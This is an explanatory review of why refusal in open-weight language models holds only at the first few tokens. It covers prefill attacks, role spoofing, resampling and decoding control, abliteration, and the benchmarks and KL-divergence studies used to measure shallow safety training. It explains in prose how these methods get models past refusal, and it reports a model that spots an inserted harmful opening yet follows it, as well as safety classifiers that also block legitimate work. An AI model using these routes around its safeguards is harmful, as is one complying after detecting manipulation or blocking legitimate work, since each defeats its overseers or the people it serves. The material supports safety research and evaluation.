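# Refusal in open-weight language models when the user controls the transcript and the decoding

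## What a local user controls, and how refusal is trained and measured

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. A base model has only been pretrained on large amounts of text. Before release, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as a request for instructions on making a chemical weapon. Refusal means declining such requests, and safety training is the part of the process that teaches it. The resulting model is called an aligned model.

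Refusal is one of several safeguards when a model runs on a company's servers, but it is almost the only one when the model runs on a user's own computer. The local user can write the start of the model's reply, change the format of the conversation and generate as many replies as time and electricity allow. How often the model still refuses under these conditions depends largely on how language models produce text.

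### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one of them. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on what developers do to a model after pretraining, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these single steps. For a reply y to a request x, that gives:

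P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it and nothing else. If someone typed in the same tokens the model had generated, the model would repeat exactly the computations it performed while generating them.

A prefill is text that a user places at the start of the model's reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned model gives 99% probability to a first token that opens a refusal. If the user supplies a ten-token opening that isn't a refusal, the first ten factors, including the one for that first token, drop out of the product that gives the reply's probability. The model then generates from the eleventh token on. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) likewise defines a prefill as a fixed opening of k tokens, after which generation begins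 at step k + 1, conditioned on both the request and the opening. Whether the model then turns back to refusal depends on how safety training changed its probabilities at later positions, which has to be tested.

### Whose turn it is

Pretraining text has no built-in user or assistant. Developers add them with a chat template, a fixed format that turns a conversation into one stretch of text and gives each message a role. Lambert lists the three traditional roles: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. The sequence normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

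Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used library for running open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either one performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model learned to take turns in training, and no part of the software enforces this.

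The model also cannot check who wrote which part, though in principle it could get some way towards that. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern templates use marker tokens that ordinary typed text cannot produce, so a model could identify the role of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the role beside it. The models tested did not follow this rule reliably, and used a mixture of cues from structure, content and style. When text imitating a user's message was placed inside a tool's output, such as a web page or an email, the models acted on it more than 95% of the time in a purpose-built test, with one exception at 72.5%. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces a similar confusion inside the model, where random text within assistant markers and unmarked text in an assistant's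 style lead to the same internal representation.

Those experiments concern an outsider who can only insert text into someone else's conversation. A local user doesn't need to imitate anything, because the user's own software assembles the token sequence, including the genuine markers. Even a model that applied the simple rule without error would therefore treat the user's words as its own.

A model's own text does leave a statistical trace. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities, while models read different texts. Post-trained models had entropy three to four times lower when continuing their own writing than when continuing other text. This gap was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A base model showed no such gap on the same texts. In *Prefill Awareness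 in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether part of the assistant's side of a conversation had come from elsewhere. The conversations concerned harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent games or blockbusters. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of insertions that contradicted its usual preference, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged a genuine reply. Stronger prompting raised the figure to 95% for text inserted into the model's reasoning.

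Some models can therefore guess that text was inserted, but they rely on cues, some of which are accidental. In one test, the evaluation software left hidden formatting tags that revealed the insertions, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. A model that recognizes an insertion may still follow it. When Wang and colleagues prefilled the opening of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion and went along with it anyway in 28% of cases.

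### What the user can set

A person running an open-weight model controls the text of every turn, including the system message, the user's messages, the assistant's earlier replies, which the user can rewrite or invent, and the opening of the current reply. Supplying that opening is called prefill. Hugging Face documents it as an ordinary option, useful for keeping an answer in a strict data format, and it does not exploit a software flaw. Prefill also works on the reasoning that some models write before their final answer.

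The user also controls the format. The chat template comes with the model as an editable file. A user can change it, use another model's template, or omit it and give the model plain text to continue, as with a base model. If safety training always used one format, its effect may depend partly on that format.

The user also controls decoding. The model supplies probabilities for the next token, and the user's software selects one. It can always take the most likely token or pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. It can also flatten or sharpen the probabilities first, or exclude unlikely tokens. The user can also resample, which means drawing many replies to the same request and keeping one. A refusal that appears 98 times in 100 therefore protects well against someone who asks once, but much less against someone who asks 500 times and reads only the replies that aren't refusals.

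All of this leaves the model's parameters as the developer released them. Local users can also change the parameters, either by further training or by abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the internal signal behind refusal. This produces a different model, so testing it does not show how well the original model's training holds when only the text, format and decoding change.

### The same controls on a hosted service

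Users of a hosted model reach it through the provider's API, and the provider decides which requests the API accepts. Anthropic's policy on this has changed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefill to developers for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists prefill among the things that now return an error. Anthropic kept that rule for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and also tells developers to leave out the usual decoding settings, since some values return an error.

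The API only partly restricts edits to earlier turns. Since Claude Fable 5.2, it has checked, for every account, that a block of the model's reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the purpose is to stop other developers from extracting the model's reasoning to train their own systems, not to protect refusal. Developers can still send an edited conversation if they choose to drop the affected reasoning.

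Providers can also place separate filters around the model. Claude Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers, programs that sort requests or replies into permitted and forbidden, and these can decline a request regardless of what the model would have written. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes such classifiers for cybersecurity and biology on the earlier Claude Fable 5. Some of them act on the prompt before the model generates any text. Refusal rates on Fable 5 are "materially higher" than on previous Claude models because the filters also catch legitimate work.

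A developer can publish the same kind of filter alongside an open-weight model, and a conscientious operator may well switch it on. But Struppek and colleagues note that anyone who runs the model locally can switch it off. This inference-time defence therefore protects against the people an operator serves, but not against the operator. The only safeguard left against the operator is whatever training put into the model's parameters.

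### What each training method trains on

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in such text. Three methods account for most of the training that turns a base model into one that answers questions and refuses requests.

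Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations. As in pretraining, the objective is to raise the probability of each token given the ones before it, but only the tokens of the reply count, so the model learns to produce replies and not to predict questions. For refusal, the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal written by a person or another model. In these examples, the reply text before each token always comes from a good refusal.

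Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply i to reply j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so only the difference in scores matters. Developers then train the language model on its own replies, favouring the kinds that score well and penalising it for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert stresses that, unlike in SFT, the training signal applies to the reply as a whole and includes information about what to avoid.

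Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh replies. Each training item contains a request, a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r. With π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before, the quantity to minimise is:

−log σ( β × [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

The first logarithm measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen reply, the second does the same for the rejected reply, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. For a harmful request, the chosen reply might be a refusal and the rejected one a compliant answer. Training widens the gap between the two logarithms without necessarily making the chosen reply more likely. Lambert describes cases where the probability of both replies falls, with the rejected one falling further.

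In their standard forms, these methods are unlikely to show the model a reply that begins harmfully and then changes to a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, observe that people writing SFT examples would be unlikely to think of writing one. In RLHF, a model that has learnt to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening, so there is little for the reward to correct. The paper calls the result shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a reply.

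### Counting successes

Most of the evidence on refusal comes as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful reply under a stated attack and judge. When there is no attack, Qi and colleagues call the same share the harmfulness rate. Either number depends on which requests the testers use, and four sets recur:

- HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions spread over 11 kinds of misuse.
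- AdvBench, in use since 2023, contains enough near-duplicates that many researchers test on a subset of 50 requests.
- StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects from disinformation to violence, and comes with written instructions for scoring the replies.
- ClearHarm has 179 requests that its makers chose to be unambiguously harmful, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

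The next step is to decide which replies count as harmful. The crudest method checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if none appears. Other methods use a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written instructions, such as the GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues used. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, a refusal scores 0. Any other reply gets one rating from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and another for how convincing it is. Its score is the sum of the two ratings minus 2, divided by 8, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

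In a hypothetical example, one model replies three times to each of five requests, A to E, and a judge scores each reply on the StrongREJECT scale.

| Request | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| B | refusal | 0.125 | refusal |
| C | 0.125 | refusal | 0.625 |
| D | refusal | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| E | 0.625 | refusal | 0.625 |

For the same model and attack, the success rate depends on how replies are scored and how many are considered. When only the first replies are scored, a phrase list counts C and E as successes because neither is a refusal, which gives a rate of 40%. A judge that requires a score above 0.5 excludes C, whose reply was vague or unconvincing, and the rate is 20%. With a threshold of 0.8, it is 0%. If a request counts as a success when any of its three replies succeeds, the same three standards give 80%, 60% and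 20%.

Real experiments show gaps of this size and larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with the 50-request version of AdvBench. One attack, which translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, had a success rate of 96.0% when judged with a phrase list and 2.7% when judged by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. For one of the models, the gap arose because 31 of the 50 replies selected for scoring only translated the request back into English. Stricter judges do not always give lower figures. For an attack built on fictional scenarios, a trained classifier found no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found 37.3%.

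A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two systems that differ only in how accurately the judge scores their output, yet their expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

More attempts at a request make at least one success more likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula shows only the general shape of the effect. The same formula applies to judging errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, the measured success rate after 100 attempts per request would be about 63%, even for a model that never gave harmful help.

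Both effects appear in a test where Nguyen and colleagues used no attack and asked Llama 2, an older model from Meta, each of the 50 requests 100 times. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% under every judge. With 100 replies, it was 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the trained classifier, 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Many of the extra "successes" were incoherent, so some of the rise is error, but a large part of it looks real.

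Struppek and colleagues designed their scoring with these problems in mind. They set the threshold for a successful attack at 0.8 and, in their main results, used the lower of two judges' scores. Both choices lower the reported success rates. They also counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of 23 prefill strategies worked in any of five variants, which raises the rates, as 115 attempts would for almost any attack. To separate the effect of the prefill from that of repetition, they gave the same models 115 attempts at each request with no prefill.

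## Token-by-token comparisons of aligned and base models

The evidence that refusal depends on the first few words of a reply begins with Qi and colleagues, who compared aligned models with their base models one token at a time. They used Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma because the developers publish both versions and because, as they explain in their June 2024 preprint, the safety training of these two families came closest to that of the leading proprietary models. The 2025 conference version gives the same figures for every experiment described here and adds one caution about interpreting them.

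Three other groups had recently noticed similar token-level patterns, and several known attacks already exploited them. Qi and colleagues proposed and tested a single explanation for the patterns and the attacks.

### Stock refusals

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". To test whether these openings affect the rest of the reply or are just a quirk of style, Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with refusal openings and let the models continue.

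Without a refusal opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. With one, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Openings that spelled out more of the refusal led to fewer harmful replies. Llama 2's rate was 16.4% with "I cannot" but 5.4% with "I cannot fulfill". Similarly, it was 14.4% with "I apologize" but 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot".

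Qi and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. In ordinary text, someone who starts by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it, and a base model has learnt that pattern. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by raising the probability of a few opening words. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but finding out whether Meta's or Google's training relied on it requires looking at what training changed further into the reply.

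### Divergence at each position

The usual measure for this is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. With p for the aligned model's next-token probabilities and q for the base model's, it is:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that had little probability under the base model. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

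Suppose, to keep the sum short, that only two things can happen at the first token: the reply starts to refuse or it starts to comply. The aligned model gives these 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is:

0.99 × log(0.99/0.2) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.8) ≈ 1.54 nats

Further into the reply, suppose the likeliest next token has a probability of 0.9 in the aligned model and 0.88 in the base model, which leaves 0.1 and 0.12 for everything else:

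0.9 × log(0.9/0.88) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.12) ≈ 0.002 nats

The first gap is more than 700 times the second. The result also depends on the order of the two models. Swapping p and q in the first example gives 3.19 nats, so figures from studies that define the measure differently are not comparable.

Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers for their measurements. Aligned models seldom write these, so the researchers generated them by giving all the HEx-PHI instructions to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safety training undone. They then ran the aligned and base models on the same requests and harmful answers, and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. The value at position 20, for example, reflects how differently the two models would continue a harmful answer after its first 19 tokens.

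The original evidence for shallow alignment is that, in both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Deep in a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted much the same next token as a model with no safety training.

Qi and colleagues' definition of the term doesn't specify how many tokens count as the first few. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with two formal conditions. The aligned model's probabilities must be within a small distance of those in the safety-training data up to some early position t₁, and within a small distance of the base model's after some later position t₂. A model that meets these conditions can be expected to produce a harmful continuation when a user supplies a harmful opening longer than t₂.

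### What the curve leaves open

The conference version cautions that KL divergence is a neutral measure, which shows how much two models differ but not whether the difference is toward refusal or compliance. If a base model is evenly split between refusing and complying, training that moves it to 90% refusal produces a divergence of 0.37 nats, and so does training that moves it to 90% compliance. A high divergence late in a reply therefore doesn't prove that training made the later tokens safer.

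The measure also picks up changes unrelated to safety, because developers train for helpfulness, tone and layout in the same process, and these also alter the next-token probabilities. *EOPSA* (2026), which presents a method for training a student model to match a safer teacher, sorts the tokens on which the two models diverge most by their role in the text. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. The rest of the divergence came from function words and other differences of style. These proportions may not apply to Qi's models, which are a different pair, but an aligned chat model and a raw base model probably differ in style at least as much as the student and teacher do.

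Later tokens in a reply are also easier to predict. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful reply, and recorded the probability that a base model gave to each actual next token. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful replies. When the preceding text makes the next word easy to predict, two competent models will tend to agree even if they were trained differently. Some of the fall in Qi's curve might therefore appear even if safety training had affected every part of the reply equally.

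Averaging over many replies can also hide a return to refusal. Suppose an aligned model turns back to refusal at exactly one point in every harmful answer, such as the end of a sentence, with a divergence of 1.54 nats there and none elsewhere. If those points are spread evenly over 100 positions, the average at each position is about 0.015 nats, so the curve would look flat and close to zero even though the model recovered every time.

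For these reasons, the curve alone cannot establish that the first tokens cause the rest of the reply to be safe or harmful. Testing that requires changing the first tokens and observing whether the rest of the reply changes.

### Supplying the first tokens

By the product rule, the probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose safety training has cut the first factor to 0.001 and left the second at 0.9. The probability of a harmful reply is then 0.0009, so a tester who asks the question will see one about once in 1,100 attempts. If the user supplies the first token, the probability rises to 0.9. For a base model with factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the probability would be 0.72 when the user only asks the question and 0.9 when the user also supplies the first token. The base model is therefore 800 times as likely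 to give a harmful reply when the user only asks the question, but the two models are equally likely to give one once the first token is supplied.

Qi and colleagues ran this test with the harmful answers they had already collected. They gave the aligned models the first k tokens of an answer and let them write the rest. As k grew, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

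Supplying five tokens of a harmful answer had about three-quarters of the effect of supplying forty, as one would expect if most of the protection is at the very start of the reply. But the results don't fit the claim that nothing protects the later positions, because 43% of replies still did not count as harmful with forty tokens in place. Some of those replies may have returned to refusing, and others may have drifted off topic or said nothing useful, as a base model's replies often do. Only 68.6% of the Llama 2 base model's replies counted as harmful when it wrote its own openings. A fair comparison would give the base model the same forty tokens, and the difference between the two models' rates would show how much of the protection comes later in the reply.

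In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained aligned models further on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which is a known way to destroy refusal. After six update steps, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities had shifted most at the first few token positions. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities at the first five positions close to the original model's and restrained later positions only weakly. The final attack success rate was 4.6% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma with the penalty, compared with 88.9% and 81.6% without it.

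Both experiments intervene on the opening and change the outcome, so they are stronger evidence about cause than the divergence curve is. The second, however, is of little use for predicting what happens when a user controls the transcript. A model that keeps its refusal openings through hostile training will still refuse when asked directly, but this does not establish how it will behave after an opening the user supplies.

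### Newer models and other kinds of training

Developers have changed their methods since Llama 2 and the first Gemma models were released. Several studies from 2026 take similar measurements on later models, though each compares a different pair.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest matching result. It compares Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a copy given an additional instruction to behave safely. Over 500 of the model's own harmful replies, the divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about position 30. The early peak is the same, although this comparison shows where a safety instruction changes the model's behaviour, which may not be where safety training changed it.

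Fu and colleagues also separated the effect of position from that of particular words. For the ten tokens with the highest divergence, they subtracted the average divergence at the positions where they occurred, and most of the divergence remained. These tokens were mainly words that typically begin a compliant answer and formatting marks for titles and bold type. This suggests that early positions matter partly because the words that commit a reply to one course usually appear there.

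If so, the divergence should peak later in a model that commits to complying or refusing later in its output. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to begin each turn with a short assessment of what the user wants, then state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The training had a different purpose, which was to resist users who spread a harmful request over several messages. The divergence between the trained and untrained models, compared under the same format, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded as the reply went on.

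When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly. Safety still depended on a short stretch of text, and training had only changed where that stretch was. Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage because a developer can train the decision directly. The advantage is smaller on a local machine, where a user who can write the start of a reply can also write the assessment and the decision.

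In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with rewards for recognising a harmful request during the reasoning stage, for keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, and for making the two agree. On safety data, the divergence from the same model before this training stayed high throughout the reply, hardly falling, while on general data it remained very low. The rewards applied to both the reasoning and the answer, so it is plausible that the change extends through the whole reply. But the training also taught a fixed pattern of assessing, justifying, refusing and redirecting, and a new pattern of writing raises the divergence whether or not it makes the model harder to push into complying. The low divergence on general data doesn't rule out this explanation, since the model has little occasion to use the pattern on ordinary questions.

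The order of the training examples seems to affect how far into a response safety training reaches. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied direct preference optimisation to copies of three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusal had been removed by abliteration. Training in stages from easy examples to hard ones, with a fresh reference model for each stage, extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens.

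None of these four studies repeats Qi's exact comparison between a released aligned model and its pretrained base, but they make it unlikely that shallowness is a fixed property of language models. Shallowness looks more like a product of common training methods, and different training can move the peak or widen it.

### When the first token is not the first word

An ordinary language model generates the first tokens of a reply first, so no experiment on such a model can fully separate a token's position from when it is generated. Diffusion language models make that possible. They start with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each of many steps, the model predicts a token for every blank at once and keeps only some of the predictions, so it may settle on a word near the end before the first word.

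In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, each in a base and an aligned version. The aligned versions refuse much as Llama 2 did. For example, 97.4% of LLaDA's safe replies to the StrongREJECT requests followed one stock pattern. Refusal words tended to emerge within the first 8% of the steps and the first 2% to 8% of the positions, so in normal use refusals still appear both early in generation and early in the text.

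To separate them, Wang and colleagues fixed a short sentence at one of five positions in the 128-token space for the reply before generation began. The sentence was a refusal for the base models and an agreement to help for the aligned models. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that led to a reply an automatic judge rated harmful.

| Model and inserted sentence | None | At 1% | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
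|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA aligned, agreement | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream aligned, agreement | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A sentence present from the first step affects the result at any position in the reply. Even when it is placed three-quarters of the way through, it raises the aligned LLaDA's rate from 1.3% to 29.7%. This can't happen in an ordinary model, which generates the earlier part of a reply before the later part exists.

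In a separate test on 100 harmful prompts, Wang and colleagues looked, at a chosen step, for a blank where a refusal word was the model's top prediction, and fixed that word in place. In the base models, doing this in the earliest steps lowered the rate of harmful replies, but doing it after about the eighth step had little effect. This may be partly because a word fixed later has fewer blanks left to influence.

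Wang and colleagues conclude that early steps shape safety regardless of position, and that being at the front of the reply amplifies the effect. The order of generation clearly has its own influence, but it is harder to say whether it outweighs position, since in Dream the agreeing sentence lost nearly all its effect when placed in the middle of the reply, even though it was present from the first step.

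The step-by-step record also shows refusals that were predicted but never produced. In the aligned LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 98% of cases, but the model kept one in only 4.1%. In its safe replies, the figures were 100% and 98%. The two groups differed in how long the refusal signal lasted before the model settled on a token, with an average of about 21 steps in safe replies and 7 in unsafe ones.

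## Theories of why training changes the first tokens most

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to a lack of training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns to refusal. People are unlikely to write such examples, and a model that already refuses is unlikely to generate them. Ordinary safety training therefore does not specify how far into a reply its effect should reach.

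In reinforcement learning, the shortage of recoveries to reward grows as refusal improves, because fewer replies open harmfully. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 replies to harmful requests in each round of training, and the model switches to refusing unprompted in 1% of the replies that open harmfully. If 80% of replies open harmfully, the round contains 800 recoveries. If only 0.1% of replies open harmfully, the round contains one recovery.

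This explains why training seldom teaches recovery, but a lack of harmful text can't be the reason DPO mainly changes the first tokens, because DPO uses harmful answers as the rejected half of each pair. Qi and colleagues' argument also doesn't explain why supervised training teaches the model so little beyond the opening, even though it covers every token of a refusal and one Llama 2 refusal they quote is 325 tokens long.

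A finding about preference data partly fills the gap in explaining DPO. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, truncated the replies in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on the truncated replies. They report that the signal distinguishing the preferred reply is often concentrated in its early tokens. If so, DPO, which learns from the contrast between two replies, would learn mostly about how they begin.

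### Why predictable tokens teach little

Lyu and colleagues argue that alignment is shallow because the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training on the remaining tokens changes the model little. They formalize this as a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The theorem starts from a property called autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of replies if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, the model gives each token after t_c a probability above 99%.

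The first step of the proof concerns the softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores for all tokens into probabilities that sum to 1. Its Jacobian, A, is the table of how much each probability changes when each score changes slightly. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, every entry is either p(1 − p) or its negative. The size of the table, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is:

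‖A‖ = 2p(1 − p)

With two tokens, ‖A‖ is 0.5 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The same small change in the scores therefore moves the probabilities about 1/25 as much when the model is nearly certain. For a full vocabulary, Lyu and colleagues prove that ‖A‖² < 2ε wherever one token has a probability above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, ‖A‖ is below about 0.14, a loose limit compared with the two-token value of 0.02.

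The next step of the proof relates the probabilities to the parameters, since training changes the parameters, which change the scores and therefore the probabilities. If the scores change at a rate of at most C with respect to the parameters, the probabilities after t_c change at a rate below C√(2ε).

The same limit applies to the gradient, which determines how a piece of training text changes the parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, each token after t_c contributes a gradient smaller than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). In the two-token case, the gradient on the scores has size √2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave the token. That is 0.71 when p is 0.5 and 0.014 when p is 0.99. The DPO gradient is a weighted difference between two sums of such terms, one for the refusal and one for the harmful answer. Late tokens of the rejected answer therefore contribute little as well, which would explain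 how DPO can train on harmful text and still mostly change the first few tokens.

The last step is an induction over training updates. After one update, the late probabilities have hardly moved, so the model is still nearly certain there, with a slightly larger ε. The next update then hardly moves them either. With s for the length of update k and B for a limit on how sharply the probabilities curve as the parameters change, ε grows by this rule:

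ε(k+1) = ε(k) + C√(2ε(k)) × s + (B/2) × s²

If the updates are small enough, the final model's late probabilities stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

### Whether real training meets the conditions

Near-certainty is realistic for highly constrained text such as program code, the example Lyu and colleagues give. But on refusals and harmful answers, the base models they measured gave the actual next token a probability of around 0.5 at late positions. With ε = 0.5, the proof only limits ‖A‖ to 1. Since ‖A‖ can never exceed 0.5 anyway, the proof adds no constraint at the measured values.

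The supervised loss has a gradient of size 1 − p on the correct token's logit, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. An opening token with a probability of 0.1 would therefore get a gradient 90 times as large as a late token with a probability of 0.99, but less than twice as large as a late token with a probability of 0.5.

Lyu and colleagues call their measurements a "soft analogue" of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text because many wordings would continue the same refusal and split the probability between them. That is a reasonable view of the base model's behaviour, but the proof is about exact tokens, and training on an exact wording still produces a sizeable gradient when much of the model's probability is on a synonym. An average of 0.5 may also mix nearly certain tokens, such as the end of a long word, with tokens that have many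 plausible alternatives. Training could then change the less predictable tokens, however late they come, and leave the predictable ones unchanged. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, dismissed near-certain predictions as a likely cause of weak gradients because they took such predictions to be rare in language models.

The induction also works only when training changes the parameters slightly. Lyu and colleagues cap the learning rate at a level that falls as the number of updates rises, which limits how far the parameters can move in total. If ε starts at 0.01 and the tolerance for late changes is 0.05, the cap allows the raw scores at late positions to move by about 0.2 in total. In the earlier example with two possible openings, raising refusal from 20% to 99% at the first token requires the scores there to move by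 at least 4.2. The guarantee covers such training only if the same updates move the early scores about 20 times as far as the late ones. Lyu and colleagues assume success at the early positions rather than deriving it.

The limit on each late token's gradient also doesn't show that most of the gradient comes from the opening tokens, because a long refusal has many late tokens. In the two-token case, five opening tokens at a probability of 0.5 contribute at most 3.5 in total, while 300 later tokens at 0.99 could contribute 4.2. The theorem better supports the claim that near-certain predictions barely change in an update, whichever tokens produced the update.

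### Learning from the model's own replies

The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own replies instead of giving it text to imitate. For this case, Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient for a request shrinks towards zero when the model's sampled replies all earn nearly the same reward, even if that reward is low. Suppose a refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer earns −1. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.8 when 80% of replies are harmful, and 0.06 when 0.1% are. Once the model refuses a request almost every time, it learns almost nothing more from that request, including how to turn back from a harmful opening.

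Their experiments used the small, older models GPT-2 and T5 on tasks such as translation and question answering, not on refusal. Three of the seven datasets contained many inputs with this problem. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped. For some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. A few written examples of recovery might similarly give reinforcement learning something to reward.

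Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, breaks the gradient down by position. Let h(t) be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Each new token can raise this expectation, lower it or leave it alone, and these changes average out to zero. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is the average, over the openings the model writes, of:

Cov( h(t), ∇ log P(y_t | earlier tokens) )

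The second term is the direction the parameters must move to make the chosen token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young defines the harm horizon as the earliest position by which the harm of the finished reply is always settled, and proves that every later position has a gradient of zero.

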